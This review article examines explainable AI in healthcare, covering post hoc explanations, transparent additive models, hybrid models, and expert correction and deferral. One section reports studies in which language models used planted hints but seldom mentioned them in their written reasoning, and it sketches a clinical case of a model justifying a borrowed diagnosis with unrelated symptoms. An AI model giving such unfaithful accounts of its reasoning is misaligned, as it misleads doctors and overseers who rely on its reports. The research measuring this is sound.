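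The problem is clearest in a model that uses only lactate, where completeness requires lactate's contribution to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average. If her lactate is 4, her predicted risk is 40% and the average is 10%, lactate contributes 30 percentage points whether the risk curve is rising steeply or falling at 4. A patient whose predicted risk equals the average gets a contribution of zero, even if a small change in her lactate would double her risk.

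Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions to extend this to models with many inputs. They first assume that the input can take a range of values around the patient's own, and that some of the baseline cases lie outside this range. They also assume that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and to follow a few straight-line segments elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

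Now suppose a doctor uses some rule to decide, from an input's contribution alone, whether the predicted risk rises or falls as that input increases. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a rising risk, and its specificity is its chance of recognising a falling one, each measured on the model for which the rule works worst. The theorem states that, for every possible rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

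A coin toss, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee more.

This is a worst-case result, so explanation methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, none of them about patients. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the response about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

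The same mistake can occur in the design of trials. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to judge the entry criteria of cancer trials. It treated values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the two treatment groups. But suppose that criterion A lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 when used alone and raises it by 0.1 when criterion B also applies. The Shapley value of A is the average of these two effects, which is zero, although dropping A would change the hazard ratio in both situations.

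The theorem leaves several options open. In a linear model the contributions do reveal what a change would do, and in other models the gradient reliably gives the effect of a very small change. Anyone who can run the model can also change an input and look at the output. For a single input, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random changes reveal whether the model responds to it with probability:

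1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change of interest, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. If L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five runs of the model are enough for a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs change together, and ten inputs need about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%.

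*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple models if the inputs include one correlated group, but that scores for whole groups of inputs can succeed. This is promising for clinical data, in which some measurements, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, form natural groups.

### Faults that appear across many patients

Despite these weaknesses, explanations have exposed serious faults. Early in the pandemic, researchers reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such networks relied on features unrelated to the disease. Developers had often taken the COVID-19 images from one source and the comparison images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

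The networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays became less accurate on new data, which suggested a fault but did not identify it. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the researchers then drew saliency maps, used a generative model to transform images, and edited other images by hand. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image.

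DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on data from other hospitals do not rule out such shortcuts, because the same shortcuts may work there. A team that looked only at accuracy might therefore never have found the problem. This is a strong argument for explanations, and it challenges the view that proof of performance is enough.

An explanation method can help researchers discover what a model relies on even if it is not very faithful. Suppose a network relies on an arrow in every image, but the maps highlight it only 30% of the time. About 30 of 100 maps would show the arrow, and researchers could confirm their suspicion by erasing the arrows and running the network again. For a single patient, a map that doesn't highlight the arrow would give little reassurance, because 70% of maps would omit it even though the network used it every time.

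Later audits of dermatology models used generated counterfactual images to find what a classifier responds to, which a heat map cannot show. In 2023 DeGrave, Cai and colleagues altered photographs of skin lesions so that classifiers rated the lesions more or less likely to be cancerous, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers relied partly on the lesion's pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

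*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* applies a similar approach to images of the retina. Eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. Realism makes the images easier to interpret, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful, since the generator may also introduce changes that don't affect the classifier's output. Researchers can check this by making each change separately and running the classifier again.

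### Decisions about one patient

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations can help developers and auditors but cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A doctor looking at a heat map is likely to assume that the network used the same features she would have looked for herself. They recommended that hospitals rely on thorough testing instead.

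The evidence largely supports critics of heat maps. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes Saporta's team as concluding that the maps are "not yet reliable enough" to validate individual clinical decisions. Hackstadt goes further, claiming that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model. This is too strong. The statement that a patient's predicted risk would fall from 40% to 25% if her lactate were 1.2 can be exactly true of a model, even though it leaves out almost everything else the model does. Hackstadt's other objection, that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a wrong prediction, is harder to answer.

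Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations let doctors weigh the reasons behind a risk, and in some cases they clearly do. Suppose an explanation attributes most of a patient's risk to a lactate of 12, but her doctor remembers that the laboratory reported 1.2. The doctor can correct the entry and run the model again. The explanation was useful because it pointed to something the doctor could check. If it had looked normal, the doctor would have learned much less, since the model could still be wrong in ways the explanation does not show. Explanations therefore give doctors good reasons to reject a prediction more often than good reasons to accept one. To accept a prediction, a doctor has to rely mainly on how the model has performed in similar patients.

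Doctors' accounts of their own decisions may be incomplete too. But if a doctor justifies prescribing an antibiotic by pointing to consolidation on an X-ray, a colleague can look at the X-ray and judge whether the reason is good, even if something else prompted the decision.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can produce reasons of this kind. Many write a chain of thought, or intermediate steps in words, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that these steps give the model extra room for computation and can make its answers more accurate. The steps do not always reflect the process that produced the answer, although they read like a record of it. Users often see less than the full steps, such as a summary by a smaller model or a label like "analysing".

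Researchers can measure whether a model's explanation is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a note that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the note probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages may not apply to current clinical use, because the test used exam-style questions and newer models have since replaced both.

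The same problem could easily arise in a hospital. A referral letter might mention that the family doctor suspects pneumonia. A language model could adopt this diagnosis because of the letter and then justify it by citing the patient's cough and fever. The hospital doctor would take this for independent confirmation when it only repeats the family doctor's opinion.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and hospitals should actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This may go too far where doctors can check the reasons. If the model cites a potassium level or a treatment guideline, the doctor can look it up, and a mistake is grounds for doubting the answer. Correct reasons support the answer as a textbook would, but they don't show that the model used them or that it will use them for the next patient.

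In some systems, the written explanation comes from a different model than the prediction. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model with access to medical reference texts makes its own prediction from the same data and writes an explanation. The software shows this explanation only if the two predictions match.

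On the test patients, the random forest was right 75% of the time and the language model 71% of the time, and they agreed on 82% of patients. Since there are only two possible answers, both were right about 64% of the patients and both were wrong about 18%. Roughly 22% of the explanations shown would therefore support a wrong prediction. The random forest was right for about 78% of patients when the models agreed and 61% when they disagreed, so agreement is some evidence that its prediction is right. A doctor could reasonably treat the language model as a second opinion, but its text does not describe how the random forest reached its prediction.

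## Transparent models, and hybrids with an opaque part

A transparent model needs no separate explanation, because people can read the calculation that produces its prediction. The best-known case for using one comes from a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one of its datasets, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of the inputs. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

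### The asthma rule

Their reason came from another program, which learned short if-then rules from the same kind of records. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

The rule accurately described the data. Pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

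Whether the prediction is right therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer. In the slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Insurers want to know how patients fare under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

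Accuracy tests would not have caught the problem, since the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A corrected model would probably have scored slightly worse on those records. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as removing that input, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, a network might rate them as low-risk without anyone knowing.

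### Additive models

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted risk. The left-hand side is its log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added without pushing the risk below 0% or above 100%. The baseline is β₀, and each f is a curve that converts the value of one input into points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

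Suppose the baseline is −2.2, a risk of 10%. In the pneumonia model, an age of 86 adds 0.35 points and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both, whose other findings add nothing, has a total of −0.85, a risk of 30%. A doctor can redo this sum by hand. Because the curves are the model, they are necessarily faithful to it.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves are built from decision trees. Training starts with only the baseline. The algorithm then takes one input, uses only that input to fit a very small tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. It does the same for the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses a single input, all the trees for age, for example, add up to one curve.

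The software then searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error and gives each of the best pairs its own term, which can be plotted as a coloured grid. Caruana and colleagues used this extended form, called a GA²M. Their pneumonia model has 46 inputs and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. They also refitted it on 100 random resamples of the patients, and a band around each curve shows how much it varies across the resamples.

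The asthma pattern was visible in the new model, and an expert could remove the term or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason, and the original project had missed both. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Patients in that range had been recorded as 0, which meant normal or not measured.

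These discoveries depended on readers who knew some medicine. A statistician with no clinical knowledge might have accepted the chest pain curve. Larger models are also harder to read. A second model, which predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. Nobody is likely to read them all, although a doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient.

### Rudin's argument

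In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues from cases like this that people should use a transparent model instead of explaining an opaque one when a decision can seriously harm someone.

Rudin criticises post hoc explanations, but she also describes practical problems that better explanations would not solve. Doctors and judges often know something that a model leaves out. They can allow for it if they can read the model, as with albumin and CURB-65, but with an opaque model they may count it twice or not at all. Complicated models also need more data entry. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, requires more than 130 items. If staff mistype 1% of items, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a list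 of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts arrests as well as COMPAS does.

The rule list came from a program that searches for the model with the smallest value of:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each added rule. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, and Rudin concedes that transparent models can take more computing and more expert time than opaque ones. She considers this extra effort small compared with the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

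Rudin suggests banning the use of opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers of opaque models to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. The weaker version seems easier to defend, because regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal performance, and it would produce the evidence the argument depends on.

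That argument depends on the claim that transparent models are usually almost as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls the opposite belief a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures of New York's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the results let her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

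### Accuracy on clinical tables

Recent comparisons support Rudin's claim if the transparent model is good. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict death within a year of a heart transplant. They used American transplants from 2000 to 2016 for training and 9,255 transplants from 2020 to 2022 for testing. *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights* compared an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with opaque models for Aboriginal perinatal mental health.

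Other comparisons used logistic regression as the transparent model. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten types of model on eight datasets from a Chinese hospital in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* examined a small group of patients. TabPFN is a large neural network that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. The table gives AUROCs from these studies and from the two models of Caruana and colleagues:

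| Task | Transparent model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 (GA²M) | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 (GA²M) | 0.784 (boosted trees) |
| Death after heart transplant | 0.647 (EBM) | 0.646 at most |
| Perinatal mental health | 0.821 (EBM) | 0.795 (random forest) |
| Wu and colleagues, dataset 2 | 0.785 (logistic regression) | 0.786 (boosted trees) |
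| Wu and colleagues, dataset 1 | 0.831 (logistic regression) | 0.887 (TabPFN) |
| Cognitive impairment in Parkinson's | 0.728 (logistic regression) | 0.822 (TabPFN) |

The additive models roughly match or beat the opaque ones. The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them level with the GA²M. The large gaps appear only where the transparent model was logistic regression, which can fit only straight-line effects unless someone prepares the inputs by hand. Wu and colleagues didn't test an additive model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 0.056 gap on dataset 1 it would have closed.

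*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It compared TabPFN with twelve established models on twelve clinical tasks, but did not include a GAM or an EBM. On every task, a form of boosted trees or a random forest outperformed the other established models, including logistic regression.

Transparent models sometimes perform worse than opaque ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a GAM, which means the opaque model ranked about 17 more pairs of cases correctly in every 1,000. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models had a limited advantage in accuracy. *Enhancing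 AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that GAMs lose more performance when many inputs act in combination. For example, if a drug harmed only patients who were old, had weak kidneys and took a second drug, no sum of the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs could represent this exactly.

So on tables of clinical measurements, a developer who proposes an opaque model should first have to show that it outperforms a well-built additive one. In the heart transplant results, all of the models, transparent and opaque, ranked patients poorly, and they did worse for Black and Hispanic recipients than for white ones. Pigot and colleagues think this weakness comes from the available data and not from the method.

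### Images, signals and free text

An additive model needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age or urea, so it can't interpret an X-ray directly from individual pixels, which lack such meaning. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues used findings from chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lobe, but these were already in the records as named items.

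A simple measurement may already contain most of the useful information in a signal. Mulder and colleagues (2024) tested the opaque Hypotension Prediction Index in surgical patients against an alarm that sounds when average blood pressure falls below a threshold, and found the two equally effective. This single result may not apply to other signals, such as heart tracings, but it suggests that developers should check whether a simple measurement works as well as an opaque model.

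For free text, *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) introduces CALM, which applies the additive idea to parts of a document, such as the sections of an admission note. A language model gives each part a score, and the prediction is the sum of these scores. The method performs competitively with opaque language models. A doctor can see how much the medication section raised the predicted risk, but not how the language model arrived at that amount from the words.

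### Simple copies of opaque models

If an opaque model already exists, developers can try to turn it into a transparent one. In distillation, they train a simple model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the opaque model's predictions instead of the patients' outcomes. The surrogate covers all patients, whereas LIME fits a simple model only to cases similar to one patient.

Developers usually report how often the surrogate and the original agree. This figure, called fidelity, can be very misleading when the event is rare. Suppose an opaque model classes 50 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. A surrogate that classes every patient as low-risk agrees with the model on the other 950, a fidelity of 95%, but misses all 50 high-risk patients. Real surrogates do better, but they also tend to fail on unusual patients, because a short list of rules is kept short by leaving out small groups. A team that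 relies on a surrogate should at least measure agreement separately among high-risk patients and in groups such as people with asthma.

A surrogate with high fidelity may also use different inputs from the model it imitates. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that relies only on age and criminal history.

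*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* is more favourable to opaque models. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how much less accurate they are than the original model. The loss was small, which suggests that a hospital could keep the accurate model and still learn most of what a transparent one would have revealed. This is reasonable if the hospital wants a general picture of the model. But the average loss can be small even when errors are large for a small group of patients, and patients still receive their predictions from the opaque model.

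A surrogate may also be too long to understand. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) worked with 301 rules that a program had extracted from a group of neural networks. The networks predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The researchers acknowledge that doctors and patients might not fully understand the rules, so they wrote a second program to summarise which factors appear in the rules that apply to a patient.

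A short list of rules can sometimes predict nearly as well as a large opaque model. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicts how long patients stay in intensive care. A model made of 1,000 trees explained 32% of the variation in length of stay, and ten rules extracted from it explained 31%. A single decision tree explained only 21%. The opaque model was useful as a source of good rules, and the hospital would not need to keep it after extracting them.

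Pigot and colleagues take a similar approach, but use real outcomes to choose what to keep. They first break the opaque model down into the average effect of each input and each pair of inputs. They then build a new model from these effects, fitting it to the patients' actual survival and dropping the effects that do not help. The result is a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points for each finding. Because the nomogram is fitted to actual survival, it does not have to copy the opaque model's mistakes.

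They applied this to five existing models and required each nomogram to keep at least 90% of the original's performance above chance. For an original with an AUROC of 0.646, the nomogram would need more than 0.9 × 0.146 + 0.5 = 0.631. All five nomograms passed, with between 9 and 30 terms. When the researchers cut them to between 5 and 11 terms, none passed, and only two passed after the remaining curves were refitted to the outcomes. Even a passing nomogram describes only how the original uses one or two inputs at a time, so it cannot be used to audit all of the opaque model.

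### Opaque corrections

Hybrid models keep an opaque part at work. In the simplest design, the opaque part adjusts the output of a transparent one:

f(x) = g(x) + h(x)

Developers might fit an additive model g first, then train a neural network h to predict g's errors. If they train both together, h can learn patterns that g could have captured, leaving g, the readable part, to contribute little to the prediction.

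A doctor can read all of g and see the size of h's correction for each patient, but not the reason for it. The hospital can also limit the correction. If g gives a patient a risk of 10% and h may change the log-odds by at most 0.5, the final risk must lie between about 6% and 15%. These bounds hold even if nobody understands h. However, a tight limit will also remove some of the accuracy h was supposed to add.

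In this design, h can undo an expert's correction to g. Suppose an expert deletes the asthma curve from g, and the developers then train h on the hospital's records. In those records, patients with asthma still die less often than g predicts, so h will learn to lower their predicted risk again. Withholding the asthma entry from h may not be enough, since a prescription for an inhaler carries much the same information. The developers would have to compare the final predictions for patients with and without asthma, because they could no longer find the problem by reading g.

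### Rules for some patients and an opaque model for the rest

A second design divides the patients instead of the calculation. In *Hybrid Predictive Models* (2021), Tong Wang and Qihang Lin combine a short set of rules with an opaque model. If a rule covers a patient, the rule makes the prediction, and otherwise the opaque model does. Training balances the accuracy of the whole system, the simplicity of the rules and the share of cases that the rules cover, which Wang and Lin use as their measure of transparency. They argue that an opaque model is often unnecessary for part of the data, so simple rules can handle those cases with little or no loss of accuracy.

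A doctor can check everything about a prediction when a rule covers the patient, but otherwise knows only that no rule applied. The share of patients covered can therefore give too favourable an impression. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients with pneumonia will die, a rule that anyone under 50 with normal breathing and normal urea is at low risk might cover 700 patients, including 5 of those who die. The system would be 70% transparent by Wang and Lin's measure, but 95 of the 100 deaths would be among patients whose predictions nobody can follow. Reporting coverage separately for patients who have the event and for those near the treatment threshold would be more informative.

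Using rules for the easy cases is still useful. Reviewers have fewer opaque predictions to examine, and they can test the opaque model on the group of patients it will be used for. Its AUROC may be much lower in that group than in all patients, because the group excludes the easy cases.

### Equations with a learned term

Drug researchers often know part of the answer in advance. After an injection, the concentration C of many drugs in the blood falls at a rate that this equation describes:

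dC/dt = −(CL/V) × C

CL is clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour, and V is the volume through which the drug appears to spread. With a clearance of 5 litres an hour and a volume of 25 litres, the concentration halves about every 3.5 hours. Researchers often don't know how clearance depends on a patient's age, weight, kidney function and other drugs. In a hybrid model, a neural network estimates clearance from these data, and the equation uses that estimate to calculate the drug's concentration over time. Janssen and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Deep compartment models* to predict levels of a clotting factor in people with haemophilia.

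The equation restricts the errors that the network can cause. As long as the estimated clearance is positive, the predicted concentration cannot fall below zero, or rise without a new dose. Pharmacologists also understand the network's output, clearance, and can test it. If the network estimates a clearance of 2.5 when the true value is 5, the model predicts that half of the drug will remain after seven hours, but a blood sample will show only a quarter. Why the network gave this patient a low clearance stays opaque, and its estimates may be badly wrong for types of patient missing from the training data, such as children.

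These assurances depend on where the learned term goes. Some hybrids add a network directly to the rate of change, so that it can represent processes missing from the equation. But the network can then produce a concentration that rises for no reason, unless the developers restrict it. If the equation itself is wrong, a flexible network can also mask the error by distorting its estimate of clearance.

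### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The most developed hybrid for images is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named findings, called concepts, and then calculates the outcome from those findings alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) tested the design on knee X-rays. Their network predicted findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade the severity of arthritis. It was about as accurate as a network that predicted the grade directly from the image.

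A radiologist can check each predicted finding against the X-ray, and if the model then combines the findings in a simple sum, anyone can check that step too. The step from the image to the findings remains opaque. Experts must also label every training image for each finding on the model's list, which is expensive, and the model may lose accuracy if the list omits something important.

The design works as intended only if each concept score carries information about its own concept and nothing else. In practice the scores are numbers, such as 0.91 for fluid around the lungs, and small differences between them can carry other information. Rudin mentions a network that responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, which marks images from machines that staff bring to patients' beds. Suppose a bottleneck model gives fluid a score of 0.97 on images with this word and 0.91 on images without it.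 A radiologist would agree with both scores, since both mean that fluid is present. But the second step can use the difference to predict a higher risk for patients whose images have the word, even though the word is not one of the concepts.

This is called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd from even numbers using two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit both answers are no, which doesn't reveal whether it is odd or even. The model still did clearly better than chance on such digits, because the concept scores contained information that their names did not suggest.

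Leakage is most likely when developers train both steps together, because training then adjusts the first step's scores to carry any information that helps to predict the outcome. Developers can instead train the second step on the experts' own labels, so that it does not learn to use small differences between scores. They can also round every score to yes or no before the second step, so that the two X-rays with scores of 0.97 and 0.91 for fluid are both marked yes. However, rounding also discards real uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become yes, and accuracy often falls.

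In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tried to recover the lost accuracy. They kept the yes-or-no concepts but predicted them one after another, so each prediction could use the earlier ones. This helps because findings often occur together. For information that no listed concept covers, they added a separate, opaque channel from the image to the outcome. It plays the same role as the correction h(x) in the simplest hybrid, but it keeps the extra information out of the concept scores, and developers can switch it off to measure how much of the model's accuracy depends on something other than the named findings.

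## How experts correct a model and take over uncertain cases

Experts label the findings for a concept bottleneck model and can remove a misleading curve from an additive model. This feedback changes the model, so it affects every later patient. Under deferral, the model does not change, and an expert takes over the cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Labels and disagreement

Most medical models learn from labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", attached to past cases. Expert labelling is slow, so developers often automate it. For CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. Experts labelled only the small sets used to check the models, as Mozannar and Sontag describe in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Three radiologists agreed on labels for 200 patients, and eight labelled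 another 500.

Developers use several experts because experts disagree. *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence*, a paper on software that reads chest X-rays, concludes that doctors differ too much in specialisation and experience for one doctor's opinion to serve as the benchmark. If three readers each misread 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8%. A senior reader can decide the cases on which they disagree. But neither a vote nor a senior reader will correct a mistake that everyone makes for the same reason, such as missing a tumour that is too faint to see.

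A biopsy or a later outcome, where one exists, makes a better training label than a radiologist's opinion. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, used British screening records in which biopsies confirmed 414 breast cancers within 39 months of a mammogram. The first radiologist to read the images had flagged only 62.7% of these cases. Some of the other tumours may have grown later, but a model trained on the first reader's opinions would learn to classify more than a third of these mammograms as normal. A radiologist who checked that model would usually agree with it, but this would not be evidence that either was right, because the model had learned to copy radiologists, including their mistakes.

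### Active learning

Active learning saves experts' time by using the model's outputs to choose which cases they label. Developers train the model on a small labelled set and run it on the unlabelled cases. They then ask an expert to label the cases that should improve the model most, retrain it, and repeat. They often choose the cases with a predicted risk closest to 50%. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez suggest choosing cases on which several models disagree.

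Letting a model choose which cases an expert labels can save a lot of work when a disease is rare. About 2% of the 60,755 British cases that Dvijotham and colleagues used for development had a confirmed cancer, so an expert who labelled 500 at random would see about ten cancers. A model that can already recognise some cancers could select a batch containing many more.

Cases that confuse a model often confuse experts too, so experts' labels for these cases may be the least reliable. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* examined predictions of how completely surgeons would remove a brain tumour. The cases where the model was wrong and least confident were similarly difficult for the human rater.

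Active learning can also miss a model's worst faults. A network that detects COVID-19 from an arrow in the corner of the X-ray may be very confident, in which case experts would not receive those images to label. The selected cases are also unrepresentative by design, so developers need a separate random sample to measure accuracy and calibration.

### Edits to an additive model

In an additive model, an expert can redraw a curve and calculate exactly how the change affects each patient. Suppose a history of asthma contributes −0.5 to the log-odds of death from pneumonia, and a patient with asthma has total log-odds of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.7, which is a risk of 15%.

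It is harder to know whether 15% is right. Deleting the term means assuming that asthma makes no difference, but doctors believe it makes pneumonia more dangerous, so her risk without intensive care may be higher than 15%. The hospital's records cannot show whether it is, because nearly all its patients with asthma received intensive care.

Edits can also make a good model worse. A doctor who didn't know that a heart rate of 0 in the pneumonia data meant normal or not measured might reasonably raise the curve at that point, because a patient whose heart has stopped is in danger. The edit would raise the predicted risk of many patients with normal heart rates.

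Experts are also more likely to correct patterns that look odd than errors that look plausible. They tend to notice a model that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, but a curve on which risk rises with urea twice as steeply as it should looks reasonable to them. Their review may therefore remove surprising patterns without making the model much more accurate. Where outcome data can show whether edits helped, developers should compare outcomes with the model's predictions before and after each one.

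### Penalties on explanations

A neural network has no curves to redraw, but experts can mark inputs that it should ignore. Ross and colleagues add these marks to the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the prediction error, where yₙₖ is 1 if patient n has diagnosis k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that diagnosis. The second term is the penalty on the explanation. Aₙ_d is 1 if an expert has marked input d as irrelevant for patient n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the log probabilities respond to a small change in that input, much like the gradient behind a saliency map. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties. If experts mark the pixels of an arrow on an X-ray,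 the loss rises whenever a small change to those pixels would change the prediction.

Ross and colleagues tested this by planting false clues. They combined breast tumour records with measurements of iris flowers, arranged so that the flowers also predicted the diagnosis. A network trained on the combined data was right 92% of the time on test cases, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements. A penalty on those measurements made its accuracy almost the same with and without them. In a second test, the shade of a grey square indicated the identity of a handwritten digit during training but not during testing. The penalty raised accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network achieved on ordinary digits.

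The researchers knew where the false clue was in both tests. In a hospital, someone has to notice it first, and the X-rays may contain other clues that carry the same information, such as the contrast typical of one machine. The penalty also covers only small changes to an input, so a network could still respond to larger ones.

The weight λ₁ is difficult to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-out cases, but if those cases contain the same false clue, having no penalty will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend a weight that makes the first two terms roughly equal in size. When the penalty's weight was far too large, their network did no better than guessing. Marking the wrong inputs can also reduce accuracy. In a test with small coloured images that followed two valid rules, penalising the easier rule reduced accuracy until the network had enough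 training data to learn the other.

When experts do not know which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues train one network, train a second with a penalty on the inputs the first relied on most, and continue until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among the networks. On the tumour data, the later networks relied less on the flowers and did better on new cases without them, although nobody had told the software that the flowers were irrelevant. The network with the most plausible explanation may still be wrong, so the expert's choice needs checking against new outcomes.

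### When dividing the cases reduces errors

Deferral accepts that a model will remain weak on some cases and tries to send them to someone who is better at them. Suppose an expert reads 1,000 scans and errs on 7%, making 70 errors. A hospital then lets a model decide the 700 easy scans, on which it errs 4% of the time, and the expert reads the 300 hard ones:

| Arrangement | Errors on 700 easy scans | Errors on 300 hard scans | Total |
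|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Model reads easy scans, expert errs on 10% of hard ones | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Model reads easy scans, expert errs on 15% of hard ones | 28 | 45 | 73 |

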